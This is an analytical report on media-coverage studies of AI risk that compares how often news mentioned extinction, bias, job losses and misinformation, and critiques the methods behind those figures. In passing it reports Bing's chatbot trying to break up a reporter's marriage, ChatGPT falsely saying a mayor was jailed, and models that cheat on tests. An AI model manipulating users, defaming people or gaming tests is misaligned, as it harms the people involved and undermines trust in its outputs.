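| Environmental | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.86% | 1.9% |

The shares fall together partly because GPT-4o rarely labelled a statement as describing no harm. The researchers had put 97 of the 1,060 statements in a "no impact" category for vague remarks, but GPT-4o gave only about five of them that label. It put the rest in other categories, which inflated those categories.

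Correcting the errors changes the ratios less than the shares, because most of the errors are in the same direction. After correction, existential risk appears in about half as many articles as bias, 27% as many as economic harm and three times as many as the environment. The figures for bias and economic harm are approximate because the team published error rates only for the broad categories that contain them.

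The correction applies error rates for statements to a share of articles, which is a weakness. If GPT-4o misclassified a quarter of the 1,647 statements it labelled existential, about 410 are errors. If each is the only statement labelled existential in its article, the true share could be as low as 4.7%. If they all appear in articles that also contain a genuine existential statement, removing them would not reduce the number of articles counted, and the genuine statements that GPT-4o missed could raise the share to 7.6%.

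The precision figure also comes from only about 48 statements, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.85, which puts the corrected share between 4.7% and 6.5%. The sample may also differ from the corpus, since GPT-4o labelled about 4.5% of the sample as existential but only 3.5% of the whole corpus. When a category is rarer, false positives make up more of the statements assigned to it, so precision in the full corpus was probably below 0.75. Adjusting for this lowers the corrected share to about 5.1%.

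Correcting for the vague remarks could raise the share instead. Some of the 16,312 articles may have contained nothing else, in which case they don't belong in the denominator. If there were 1,000 such articles, the corrected share would rise from 5.7% to 6.1%. So "5% to 7%" is a safer description of existential risk's share of harm articles than "7.24%".

The comparison with bias is less certain. In GPT-4o's count of articles, existential risk appeared just over half as often as bias, but the people who labelled the sample found 38 statements about existential risk and 37 about bias. Both counts are small, and chance could explain much of the difference. The safest conclusion is that existential risk got between half as much attention as bias and about the same amount.

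GPT-4o's errors can distort a ratio by a factor of about two. It found 1,647 statements about existential risk in the corpus and 466 about the concentration of power, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. But it caught only 27% of the sample's statements about the concentration of power, and correcting both counts lowers the ratio to about 1.8 to 1. The human labels give a similar ratio, 38 to 22.

Corrections like these can't remove every risk of using a language model to do the sorting. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports a test of 18 models on 37 social science labelling tasks, with more than 13 million labels. By choosing among ordinary models and prompts, a researcher could have made a non-existent effect appear in 94% of the cases tested, or hidden a real one in 98%. Neither accurate labelling nor careful prompting removed the danger. The tests concern whether a difference between groups is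 statistically significant, so they don't give an error margin for the 7.24%. They are a reason to distrust close comparisons, such as the one between existential risk and bias, which a different model or prompt could easily reverse. They cast much less doubt on the comparison between existential risk and economic harm, because only enormous errors could close a gap of more than three to one.

### What the corpus leaves out

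The missing articles could matter more than the mislabelled ones. The team could read only 26% of the articles they had selected, and they note in their six-country study that such a sample represents freely accessible news. If the unreadable articles reported harms as often as the readable ones did, existential risk would have to appear in about 18% of the unreadable harm articles, two and a half times the rate in the readable ones, to reach 15% of all harm articles. It would have to appear in about 3% of them for the overall share to fall to 4%. Subscription newspapers could conceivably differ that much from free sites in either direction.

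Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, identified 7,787 articles from 2016 to 2025 in the Wall Street Journal, a subscription newspaper, that used terms for both AI and risk. Software that groups words that tend to occur together identified 14 recurring topics about AI risk, which Shen matched to the MIT list. These topics fell under privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. None produced a usable measure for discrimination or for AI system safety, where the MIT list puts dangerous capabilities. So including the Journal would probably not have raised coverage of existential risk much relative to job losses, and it might have lowered the share about bias. But this method picks up subjects that recur across many articles, so it would miss extinction if the Journal mentioned it only in passing, and a business newspaper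 may not be typical of subscription news.

The study was limited to English by choice, since GDELT translates news from 65 languages and lets users search the translations. The French and German articles in the corpus therefore come from outlets that publish in English, whose readers are probably more international than those of the main national papers. So the study shows little about how often most people in France, Germany or Japan read about extinction in their own language.

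GDELT also returns at most 250 articles per request, and far more than 250 articles a day might contain "artificial intelligence" when AI dominates the news. Unless the team split such days into shorter periods, they would have missed the excess, and missed the most on the busiest days. If the busiest days included those after the extinction statement of May 2023, the corpus may contain too few articles from the period that critics remember best.

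The 7.24% is an average over 34 months ending in October 2024. The first eleven came before ChatGPT, so the average combines a quiet period with the alarm of 2023 and what followed. AI coverage has grown since. In Shen's data, articles about AI risk made up 0.31% of the Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025, the first full year after the corpus ends. The comparison with the environment is probably the most out of date. According to Fortune (2026), data centres "were not yet a political issue at all" when Hinton left Google in May 2023, and they have since become one. The corpus also ends almost two years before an extinction warning went viral in September 2026, so its figures for both subjects describe an earlier period of AI news.

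## News from six countries sorted by a different list of risks

In July 2025, six months after the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues released a second count of AI news. In it, a category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appears in 20% of the American articles that report a harm, about three times the first study's 7% for catastrophic risk. The two studies seem to have used the same articles, and almost all of the difference comes from the list of risks. The 20% is therefore not evidence that catastrophic risk got more coverage than the first study found.

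### The same articles with new labels

The second study uses 31,252 AI articles from English-language outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published in the same 34 months as those in the first. These articles are almost certainly a subset of the first study's 27-country corpus, because Allaham and colleagues' counts for the six countries in that corpus add up to the same total: 18,399 from the United States, 4,957 from India, 4,846 from the United Kingdom, 1,373 from Israel, 1,193 from Australia and 484 from South Africa.

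The team again used GPT-4o to find negative effects, and it found 36,793 in 12,385 articles. The team probably ran the filter a second time, so GPT-4o may not have picked exactly the same harm articles as before. If the filter had run only once, the two papers' totals would imply that GPT-4o found some effect of AI in 67% of the articles from these six countries and 99% of those from the other 21, which is hard to believe.

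The team's main change was to replace its own 12 broad categories with the seven domains of the MIT list. It also checked GPT-4o against 300 hand-labelled statements instead of 1,060. The model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.60 to 0.90, and it scored 1.00 on the safety domain. But broad domains are easier to apply, because labelling a story about a malfunction as one about a hostile AI does not count as an error if both belong in the same domain.

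The paper gives each share as a proportion of "the total number of articles from that country", which means articles reporting a harm, not all AI articles. The six national totals in the appendix show this, because they add up to 12,385. The American total is 7,983, though the main text once gives it as 7,893, with two digits swapped. The 20% is therefore a share of articles reporting a harm, like the 7%. The safety domain's share of all 18,399 American AI articles is 8.7%.

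### The shares

An article can again count under several domains.

| Domain | US articles | US share | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 2,982 | 37.4% | Israel, 25.2% | South Africa, 44.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 2,484 | 31.1% | United States, 31.1% | Australia, 38.7% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 1,616 | 20.2% | India, 15.5% | Israel, 25.9% |
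| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 1,604 | 20.1% | Australia, 14.4% | Israel, 21.4% |
| Misinformation | 1,560 | 19.5% | Israel, 15.4% | Australia, 21.9% |
| Privacy and security | 1,151 | 14.4% | United States, 14.4% | Israel, 18.8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 731 | 9.2% | Israel, 6.4% | United Kingdom, 10.9% |

(The paper's main text rounds the first and fourth American shares down, to 37.3% and 20.0%.)

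Some of the national differences are uncertain. In Israel, 57 of 266 articles fell in the safety domain, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 27%, so its lead over the United States is weak evidence of a real difference. The *Jerusalem Post* website supplied 71% of the Israeli articles, and the *Daily Maverick* supplied 72% of the South African ones. In the larger samples, which are more informative, malicious use came first in the United Kingdom and India, and socioeconomic and environmental harm came first in the United States. The safety domain did not come first in any of the six countries.

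Researchers give that domain more prominence than journalists do. Slattery and colleagues found it in over 75% of the lists and frameworks they collected. Allaham and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference in priorities, with the press paying more attention to tangible effects on society. They may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because a framework is more likely than an article to touch on any given domain. The average framework covers eight of MIT's 24 sub-domains, whereas the average harm article contains about three statements of harm.

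### Why 20% is not the share for catastrophic risk

In the version of the MIT list that the team used, the safety domain has five sub-domains: AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, dangerous capabilities, lack of capability or robustness, lack of transparency, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Only the first two have much to do with catastrophe, so the domain also includes stories about a delivery robot that gets stuck at a kerb or a bank that can't explain why its software refused a loan.

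The team's examples show how varied the domain is. It included complaints about unreliable products at left-leaning American outlets, such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", and AI "annihilat[ing] humankind in some sort of existential catastrophe" at right-leaning ones. Two outlets could therefore have the same share without covering any of the same dangers. The team published no counts for these examples, and the contrast between left and right may be weaker than the examples suggest. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets also published only 5.8% of the American articles in the second study, so they have little effect on the national figure.

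Databases of AI incidents, which draw heavily on news reports, show that malfunctions can make up almost all incidents in the safety domain. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures, 253 of the 261 incidents in that domain come under lack of capability or robustness. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) grouped English and Chinese news reports into 54,386 incidents. Lack of capability or robustness was the most common sub-domain, at 19.8%. Neither misaligned goals nor dangerous capabilities made the top six, so each was below 6%.

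But incident databases leave out warnings about the future. Zhang and colleagues set aside articles that discussed a risk without describing a specific event, a group that would include most extinction stories. In a random sample of 2,000 AI articles, they found 407 such discussions and only 193 reports of events. The socioeconomic and environmental domain, which includes job losses, comes first in American news, yet the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* has no more than three such incidents for any year. So extinction stories probably make up a larger proportion of the safety domain in the news than the incident databases suggest.

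The 20% also leaves out some catastrophic risks. The MIT list puts weapons development and mass harm under malicious use, in the same sub-domain as ordinary cyberattacks. It puts a race between AI developers that leads to unsafe releases under socioeconomic harm. Passive loss of control, through over-reliance on AI, comes under human-computer interaction. The total share for catastrophic risk could therefore be above or below 20%.

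### What the domains do to present harms

The seven domains also make it hard to tell how much coverage some present harms received. False information, for example, is split between two domains. A chatbot giving voters the wrong polling date by mistake counts as misinformation, while a campaign using the chatbot to spread wrong dates on purpose counts as malicious use. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that AI-generated disinformation fits both domains, but they assigned each risk to the most relevant one, and GPT-4o also had to choose one label for each statement. The share of American harm articles about false information of either kind could be anywhere from 19.5%, if none of the malicious-use articles concerned it, to 50.6%, if all of them did and none overlapped with the misinformation articles. In the *Wall Street Journal* study, Shen avoided this forced choice by letting each topic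 count partly towards several sub-domains, according to how closely its vocabulary matched their definitions.

Jobs and the environment have the opposite problem, because they share a domain with inequality, the concentration of power and weak regulation. Most of the 37% is probably about jobs and money, since economic harm was far more common than environmental harm in the 27-country study. The figure is therefore not good evidence that the press covered the energy use of data centres thoroughly.

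Even the discrimination domain covers more than the bias that critics such as Buolamwini have in mind. Its share was 36.1% at right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% at left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match. The domain also includes toxic content such as hate speech, so its overall share doesn't measure how much attention discrimination against minorities received.

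### The 7% and the 20% side by side

| | 27-country study | Six-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Existential risk | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| What it covers | Extinction or the collapse of civilisation | Misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities, malfunctions, lack of transparency, AI welfare |
| Articles in the category | About 1,180 of 16,312 | 2,366 of 12,385 |
| Share of harm articles | 7.2% | 19.1% |
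| Share in the United States | About 6.7% (includes Canada) | 20.1% |
| Share of all AI articles | 2.8% | 7.6% |

The choice of countries explains little of the gap. Even if all 1,180 existential articles in the first study came from the six countries in the second, they would make up only 9.5% of the 12,385 harm articles there, half of 19.1%. The true figure was probably close to 7%. Existential risk appeared in 6.7% of North American harm articles, and about nine in ten AI articles from that region were American. Europe's share was higher, at 9.0%, but the United Kingdom supplied far fewer articles than the United States. Paywalls could have biased both studies, but they can't explain why the results differ, since the articles are apparently the same.

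GPT-4o's mistakes don't explain the gap either. Correcting for them lowers the first study's figure to about 5.7%, which makes the gap wider.

The remaining explanation is the definitions, and the hand-labelled statements from the first study suggest that they are enough. Of those 1,060 statements, 38 were existential. Another 43 had labels that clearly match the rest of MIT's safety domain: poor performance (20), threats to people's safety (17) and disruption of service (6). With this narrow matching, existential statements make up 47% of the domain. A looser matching adds ethical risks (28), which include lack of transparency, and operational misuse (57), which includes unsafe autonomous systems. The existential share then falls to 23%.

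If between 23% and 47% of the articles in the safety domain mentioned extinction or collapse, existential risk would have a share of

$$19.1\% \times 0.23 \approx 4.4\% \quad \text{to} \quad 19.1\% \times 0.47 \approx 9.0\%$$

of harm articles in the six countries. That range includes both the published 7.2% and the corrected 5.7%. The calculation is rough, because it applies proportions of statements to articles and depends on how one matches the two lists, but it shows that the two studies can agree about how often the news mentioned extinction.

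The choice of list can still change how much coverage each danger seems to get. In the American articles, the safety domain has almost exactly the same share as discrimination and toxicity, and a critic could cite this as evidence that speculative fears got as much space as discrimination. But if only a quarter to a half of the safety articles mention extinction, those articles are only about a quarter to a half as common as articles on discrimination and toxicity.

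### What counts by sub-domain would reveal

Allaham and colleagues could probably settle much of this with data they already have, because GPT-4o's labels were finer than the seven published totals. They wrote that they gave GPT-4o the sub-domains as labels and then added up the results by domain, partly because the sub-domains will change as new risks emerge. (Slattery and colleagues have since added one, for risks from AI systems interacting with each other.) But the instructions printed in the appendix list the 32 labels from the first study, including "existential_threats".

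If GPT-4o used the MIT sub-domains, the most useful figure would be the number of articles with at least one of three labels: misaligned goals; dangerous capabilities; or cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. That would give a rough estimate of catastrophic risk's share without counting any article twice, but it would probably be too high because it would include ordinary malware and models that cheat on tests. If GPT-4o used the older labels, the team could count the articles labeled existential and compare their share with the 7%.

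Other datasets can't supply the missing breakdown, because they differ in what the domains contain. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker, 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. In RiskNet, cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm are more common than fraud and scams, at 18.2% against 11.8%. Using the tracker to break down the news figure for malicious use would suggest that the coverage was mostly about scams, while using RiskNet would suggest that more of it was about attacks and weapons.

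Labels for each article would also let researchers test for crowding out by comparing individual articles. The published totals don't allow this because they don't show which dangers appeared in the same article.

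## Smaller studies of newspapers and headlines

Weiss-Blatt and Nielsen both cite a study in which 37% of British headlines about AI in early 2023 warned of "impending danger". That is five times the share of harm articles in which the 27-country study found existential risk. The two figures are compatible because the British one covers danger of every kind. Other researchers have studied smaller collections of news, often reading every text themselves. Few of them counted extinction or loss of control separately, and those who came closest to doing so found such risks in a small minority of texts.

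### "Impending danger" in British headlines

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines from national and regional British outlets between 1 January and 30 May 2023. Each headline had to contain a term such as "AI", "ChatGPT" or "Bard", Google's chatbot at the time. They identified six themes from recurring patterns in the headlines, rather than starting from a list of dangers.

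| Theme | Headlines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% |
| Explanation | 173 | 26% |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% |
| Negative capabilities | 77 | 11% |
| Unclassified | 32 | 5% |
| Experiment (usually a journalist trying out a chatbot) | 28 | 4% |
| Humour | 24 | 4% |

Headlines about dangers or negative capabilities outnumbered positive ones by 325 to 89. Weiss-Blatt cites the figure of 13% for positive headlines in a Freethink article about predictions of extinction. But the "impending danger" theme depends on tone, and includes any headline that uses strong language about imminent damage or disruption, whatever the damage might be.

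The three examples that Roe and Perkins printed show how broad the theme is. The *Daily Mail*'s "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" is about employment. *The Independent*'s "Elon Musk to launch 'TruthGPT' after warning of danger of 'annihilation'" mentions extinction but is mainly about a product launch. *The Telegraph* reported that the head of OpenAI had urged American senators to regulate AI "amid risk of catastrophe", without specifying the catastrophe.

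Roe and Perkins did not divide the 248 danger headlines by subject, so their published numbers don't give the share that were about extinction or jobs. The examples show only that each subject came up at least once.

Fraud and cheating mostly fall outside the danger theme. A headline about a criminal using ChatGPT would belong under negative capabilities, which also includes errors and failures that had already happened. One headline in that theme was about a mayor who threatened to sue after ChatGPT claimed he had been jailed for bribery, and another was about a chatbot that failed a French philosophy exam. "Expert says children use AI for homework… but don't worry" was unclassified. The themes therefore roughly separate forecasts from events, rather than extinction from present harms. A prediction of mass layoffs, for example, counts as impending danger, although critics of doom coverage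 would want more stories about lost jobs.

The collection also ends on 30 May, the day of the extinction statement, so it misses nearly all the headlines that followed. It covers the pause letter and Hinton's resignation, but 298 of the 671 headlines appeared before April. Extinction may well have been more common in British headlines in June than in the five months the study covers.

### Four European newspapers in January 2024

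The 27-country study covered only articles in English. In *Rethinking the Relation between Media and Their Audience*, González-Arias and López-García (2024) examined newspapers in three other languages: *Le Figaro* in France, *El País* in Spain, *Le Soir* in French-speaking Belgium and *Público* in Portugal. They took all 290 texts from January 2024 that mentioned AI and found 271 statements about its risks, which they sorted into 14 categories.

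| Category | Share of risk statements |
|---|---|
| Manipulation of public opinion | 25% |
| General disarray and uncertainty | 13% |
| Misappropriation of content | 13% |
| Job disruption | 12% |
| Loss of privacy and security | 8% |
| Increased inequality | 7% |
| Bias and discrimination | 2% |
| Worsening of the environmental crisis | 2% |
| Six other categories | 2% to 6% each |

Extinction has no category of its own. The researchers mention threats to human survival in their description of the category "general disarray and uncertainty", along with stress at the speed of change, rivalry between the United States and China, and risks that nobody can measure. One of their two examples comes from an article on the Doomsday Clock, in which a former governor of California listed AI beside nuclear bombs, carbon emissions and dangerous pathogens. The other is a remark that AI carries an intrinsic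 risk unlike any known before. Neither explicitly mentions extinction. If all statements about human survival are in this category, extinction's share was at most 13% and probably much lower. In the 27-country study it was about 3.5% of statements.

The disarray category is more than six times as large as the bias category, but it includes so much besides extinction that the comparison is poor evidence that extinction got more coverage than bias.

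Coverage in a single month also depends heavily on events. That January, the World Economic Forum named misinformation as one of the gravest global risks, in a year when billions of people were due to vote, and newspapers were following the *New York Times*'s accusation that OpenAI had used its work without permission. Both stories match the risks at the top of the table. The papers also differed widely: general disarray made up 22% of the risk statements in *El País* but 2% in *Le Figaro*, where manipulation of public opinion reached 42%. With only four newspapers, the average could have been quite different if the researchers had been able to use *Le Monde*, their first choice for France.

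### What cautionary stories warn about

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked what lesson each news story about AI conveys. Their corpus contains 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 in 12 English-language outlets from North America, China, India and the Middle East. The abstract describes 12,924 articles about AI, but that total includes a comparison group of 4,000 that mention AI only in passing or matched the search by accident, such as articles about Air India. The outlets include the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, subscription papers of the kind that paywalls tended to keep out of the 27-country corpus.

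Two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and then reduced it to a few keywords. An article counted as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 terms: accountability, caution, ethics, fairness, justice, privacy, prudence, responsibility, risk, safety, security, transparency and trust. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than those from the other three regions.

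These keywords do not show what the caution was about. A story with the moral "safety" could be about children using chatbots or about a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. Piper and Pearman published no share for extinction, lost jobs or misinformation. "Fairness" is the closest keyword on the list to bias, but they gave no separate figure for it.

In the same paper, the morals most distinctive of North American coverage include exploitation, greed, bias, risk and skepticism. North American stories were most negative about AI when they covered politics, and they also tended to be negative when they covered media, entertainment or law. These results fit coverage of election deepfakes, copyright suits and the conduct of technology companies better than coverage of extinction. This is weak evidence, though, because a story about a reckless race to build superintelligence could also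 have greed as its moral.

Much of the gap between regions may reflect how North American papers cover news in general. The models rated 33% of North American AI articles as negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere, but they rated 41% of the comparison articles on other subjects in the same North American papers as negative. Once Piper and Pearman adjusted for sentiment, the gap in caution shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0.

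That adjustment may go too far, because a warning about AI is likely to make an article negative, and removing the effect of negativity can also remove some of the caution the researchers wanted to measure. In the printed instructions, the researchers also asked the models how each story represented AI, which is an odd question about the comparison articles if they used the same wording for those.

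The share of articles found to have a cautionary moral also depended on which model labelled them, even when the articles were the same. For one version of the instructions, the published regression implies that Gemini found a cautionary moral in about 65% of North American AI articles and GPT-4o in about 48%. This 17-point difference is larger than the difference between North America and the other regions. Piper and Pearman have released their labelled data, so other researchers could search the morals of the 8,924 articles for mentions of extinction, or code the articles again with a list of specific dangers.

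### Before ChatGPT

Fear of losing control of AI appeared occasionally in the news decades before 2023. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. They extracted more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one and mark any of seven concerns it expressed. Loss of control, which they illustrated with Skynet from the *Terminator* films, came up 231 times, in fewer than 3% of the paragraphs.

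The true number was probably somewhat lower, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern even if only one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. If the error rate was the same for loss of control, about 190 mentions would remain. But loss of control does not cover every story about the end of humanity, because they had a separate category for a "singularity" in which machines replace or kill people. They published that category's frequency only as a line on a chart.

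Loss of control more than tripled as a share of the paper's AI articles between the 1980s and the 2010s. Worry about AI's effect on jobs also rose sharply in the later years. Coverage of one fear therefore did not visibly displace coverage of the other, although both might have displaced something else. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the 30 years.

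The list of seven concerns shows how much the idea of AI risk has changed. It includes cyborg soldiers and slow scientific progress but not bias, privacy or misinformation, so the study can't show whether loss of control got more coverage than those harms.

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, used a list that is closer to today's debate. They sampled 399 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Of these, 190 mentioned at least one risk, most often the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs or threats to privacy. The paper shows counts for each risk only as bars on a chart. The closest it comes to a figure for extinction is the 34 articles (8.5% of the sample) whose main topic was "threats", a label the researchers did not define. Another 25 articles were mainly about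 ethics, and 143 were mainly about business and the economy.

The coders also rated how specifically each article discussed a risk. Articles were relatively specific about misuse, lost jobs and privacy, more so than about any of the benefits. Those that mentioned a threat to human existence or a runaway AI tended to be vague about it, as one would expect if extinction was mostly mentioned in passing.

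*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) has the most recent sample from before ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI published from July 2021 to June 2022: 100 from the *Wall Street Journal*, 60 from the *New York Times* and 48 from the *Washington Post*. Each article had to mention AI in its title or first paragraph, which excluded those that only referred to it in passing later on.

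| Cost or risk of AI | Share of the 208 articles |
|---|---|
| Technical shortcomings | 53% |
| Power, regulation and oversight | 27% |
| Bias, marginalisation and inequality | 25% |
| Surveillance and privacy | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 19% |
| Crime, war and security | 10% |
| Fake news and deepfakes | 9% |
| Unforeseen risks or runaway AI | 9% |
| Mass job losses | 2% |

About 19 articles mentioned unforeseen or runaway risks, roughly a third as many as mentioned bias. Between 64% and 82% of the sample mentioned some downside of AI, so these 19 make up 11% to 14% of the articles that did. Even that share overstates the coverage of catastrophic risk, because an unforeseen risk need not be catastrophic.

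Vicsek and colleagues found the threat to humanity's existence in only "a few articles". Their chart shows every type of drawback that reached 5% but not this one, so the number was probably ten or fewer. Fear of mass unemployment was similarly rare, appearing in five articles. Almost no articles used the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence", and those that did tended to criticise them as hype. A more common complaint that year was that AI did not work as well as its makers had promised.

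### Lists that leave extinction out

*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) reports high percentages for several dangers but gives no figure for extinction. Nguyen and Hekman analysed 3,098 articles from *The Guardian*, the *New York Times*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, published between January 2010 and May 2021. Their software searched for phrases that signalled one of four "data risks". For example, "racism" signalled data bias and "fake news" signalled information disorder.

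| Data risk | Articles | Share of all 3,098 | Share of articles naming a data risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data bias | 931 | 30% | 56.2% |
| Surveillance | 756 | 24% | 45.3% |
| Cyber-war and cyber-crime | 621 | 20% | 36.5% |
| Information disorder | 279 | 9% | 16.9% |

Extinction is missing from the results because it was not on the list of risks the software searched for. The software would have recorded no risk in a feature on whether superintelligent machines will kill everyone, unless the journalist also mentioned privacy, hacking or another risk on the list. Anyone who cites these results as proof that bias dominated the news and extinction was absent would be wrong about extinction.

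The study's four data risks also leave out job losses. Nguyen and Hekman separately grouped the articles by subject, and 93 fell under "automation of labour". The study records 37 of those as mentioning data bias and 14 as mentioning surveillance, but an article about robots replacing factory workers counted as having no data risk if it mentioned none of the four. These omissions are reasonable in a study of data risks, but they make the results unsuitable for comparing present harms with catastrophic ones.

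A short list also inflates the shares of the risks on it. About 1,700 articles named at least one of the four data risks. If another 300 named none of these but discussed extinction or lost jobs, adding those two subjects to the list would raise the denominator to 2,000. The share for data bias would then fall from about 56% to 47%, even though journalists wrote about bias just as often.

When a study puts extinction in a broad category, readers can learn almost as little about its coverage as when the study has no category for it. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, used software to find recurring topics in 836 English and 826 Spanish news articles, mostly published between 2019 and 2024, and grouped the topics into six narratives. They included "risks of extinction" in a narrative called "AI versus human", which also covers articles on whether a computer could devise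 a theory of everything. That narrative's share of coverage would therefore be a poor measure of how often the articles discussed extinction.

### Alarming headlines and extinction coverage

The studies counted different things, so the figures below can't be ranked against each other. Few of the studies measured coverage of both extinction risk and the harms that critics compare it with.

| Study | Texts | Extinction or loss of control | Bias | Job losses | Misinformation |
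|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | 8,000+ paragraphs, 1986–2016 | Under 3% (loss of control) | No category | Chart only | No category |
| Chuan and colleagues | 399 articles, 2009–2018 | 8.5% (main topic "threats") | Chart only | Chart only | No category |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 3,098 articles, 2010–2021 | No category | 30% | No category | 9% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, 2021–2022 | "A few articles"; 9% for unforeseen or runaway risks | 25% | 2% | 9% |
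| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 articles, 2022–2024 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 headlines, 2023 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| González-Arias and López-García | 271 risk statements, 2024 | Up to 13% | 2% | 12% | 25% (manipulation of public opinion) |

Articles about AI use the language of danger much more often than they mention extinction, whichever figure for extinction is used. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) measured this language using groups of words that evoke the same kind of situation, and found at least one danger-related group in 37.7% of articles before ChatGPT and 44.8% afterwards. These groups include words such as "risk", "harm" and even "safe", so an article about a safe self-driving car could count. The tone of AI news did become more alarmed after ChatGPT, but the rise in these words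 could come from coverage of deepfakes, cheating students or extinction.

Editors write headlines to attract readers, so headlines can be more alarming than the articles beneath them. They can also be alarming about something minor. In February 2023 the *New York Times* ran a front-page headline saying that Bing's chatbot had "creeped" its reporter out. According to Freethink, Microsoft's chief technology officer called the story one of the most read in the paper's history. The conversation became famous because the chatbot tried to break up the reporter's marriage, which is unsettling but has little to do with extinction. People who remember many frightening AI headlines from that spring may be thinking of ones like this.

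Even the balance between good and bad news depends on which months and methods researchers choose. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) analysed the sentiment of headlines from November 2022 to March 2023. According to Vicsek and colleagues, it found that positive coverage still dominated. Roe and Perkins covered two more months, when the pause letter and Hinton's resignation were in the news, and they judged headlines by theme rather than sentiment.

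Although 37% of the British headlines were about danger, the share about extinction could have been low. If extinction had the same share of the 325 negative headlines as it had of harm articles in the 27-country study, about 7%, it would have appeared in 24 headlines, or 3.5% of the 671. That is probably too low for the spring of 2023, when warnings of extinction were unusually prominent. If a third of the 248 danger headlines were about extinction, its share of all the headlines would be 12%. If half of them were, it would be 18%.

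## Whether reporting on present harms fell as other AI coverage grew

Neither a 34-month average nor five months of headlines can show whether other AI coverage crowded out reporting on present harms, because crowding out is a change over time. Two longer series come closer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tracks news of AI incidents. The number of incidents has risen, but their share of AI news has slipped. The other series, drawn from the news database GDELT, tracks news about how to govern AI. Emphasis on jobs and on privacy usually grew in the same months as emphasis on risk. Neither pattern fits the idea that alarm about AI steadily displaced reporting on its present harms, although newsrooms may still have dropped some stories.

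### What the OECD counts

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". Each day the OECD's software examines about 1,000 events tagged with AI concepts. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes whichever label most of its articles received.

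An incident is an event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

The series counts events, so a scandal covered on front pages around the world adds one to the count, as does a lawsuit covered by two local papers. It therefore shows how many separate events journalists reported, not how much they wrote about each. Long-running stories can be counted more than once, because the software attaches articles to an event for only four days and later articles are likely to enter as a new event.

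The monitor also picks up only a small part of the coverage of harm. The OECD says in one place that it finds about ten incidents and hazards a day and in another that it finds 30, which is 1% to 3% of the AI events it examines. In the 27-country study, 38% of AI articles mentioned some harm. Presumably most of these articles were about something else, or about a general problem rather than a particular event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the resulting bias in databases built from news, which contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few chronic or diffuse harms. Such a database can record a chatbot defaming a mayor but may miss the gradual rise in data centres' electricity use.

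The series also includes predictions of future catastrophe. On 2 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a warning by Elon Musk that AI could cause human extinction, classified as a hazard with death as the type of harm. The day before, it had listed a prediction that superintelligent AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values. Some listed hazards are not dangers. In late June the OECD listed a camera system that helps German lifeguards spot drowning swimmers and a Mexican student project to predict forest fires. The models' stated reason was that such tools could plausibly prevent harm, but the definition requires that a hazard could plausibly cause it.

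In a small sample of 33 entries from the end of June and the start of December, 17 were hazards, meaning they described harm that had not happened. Incidents alone are therefore a better measure of whether reporting on present harms fell.

### More incidents and a smaller share

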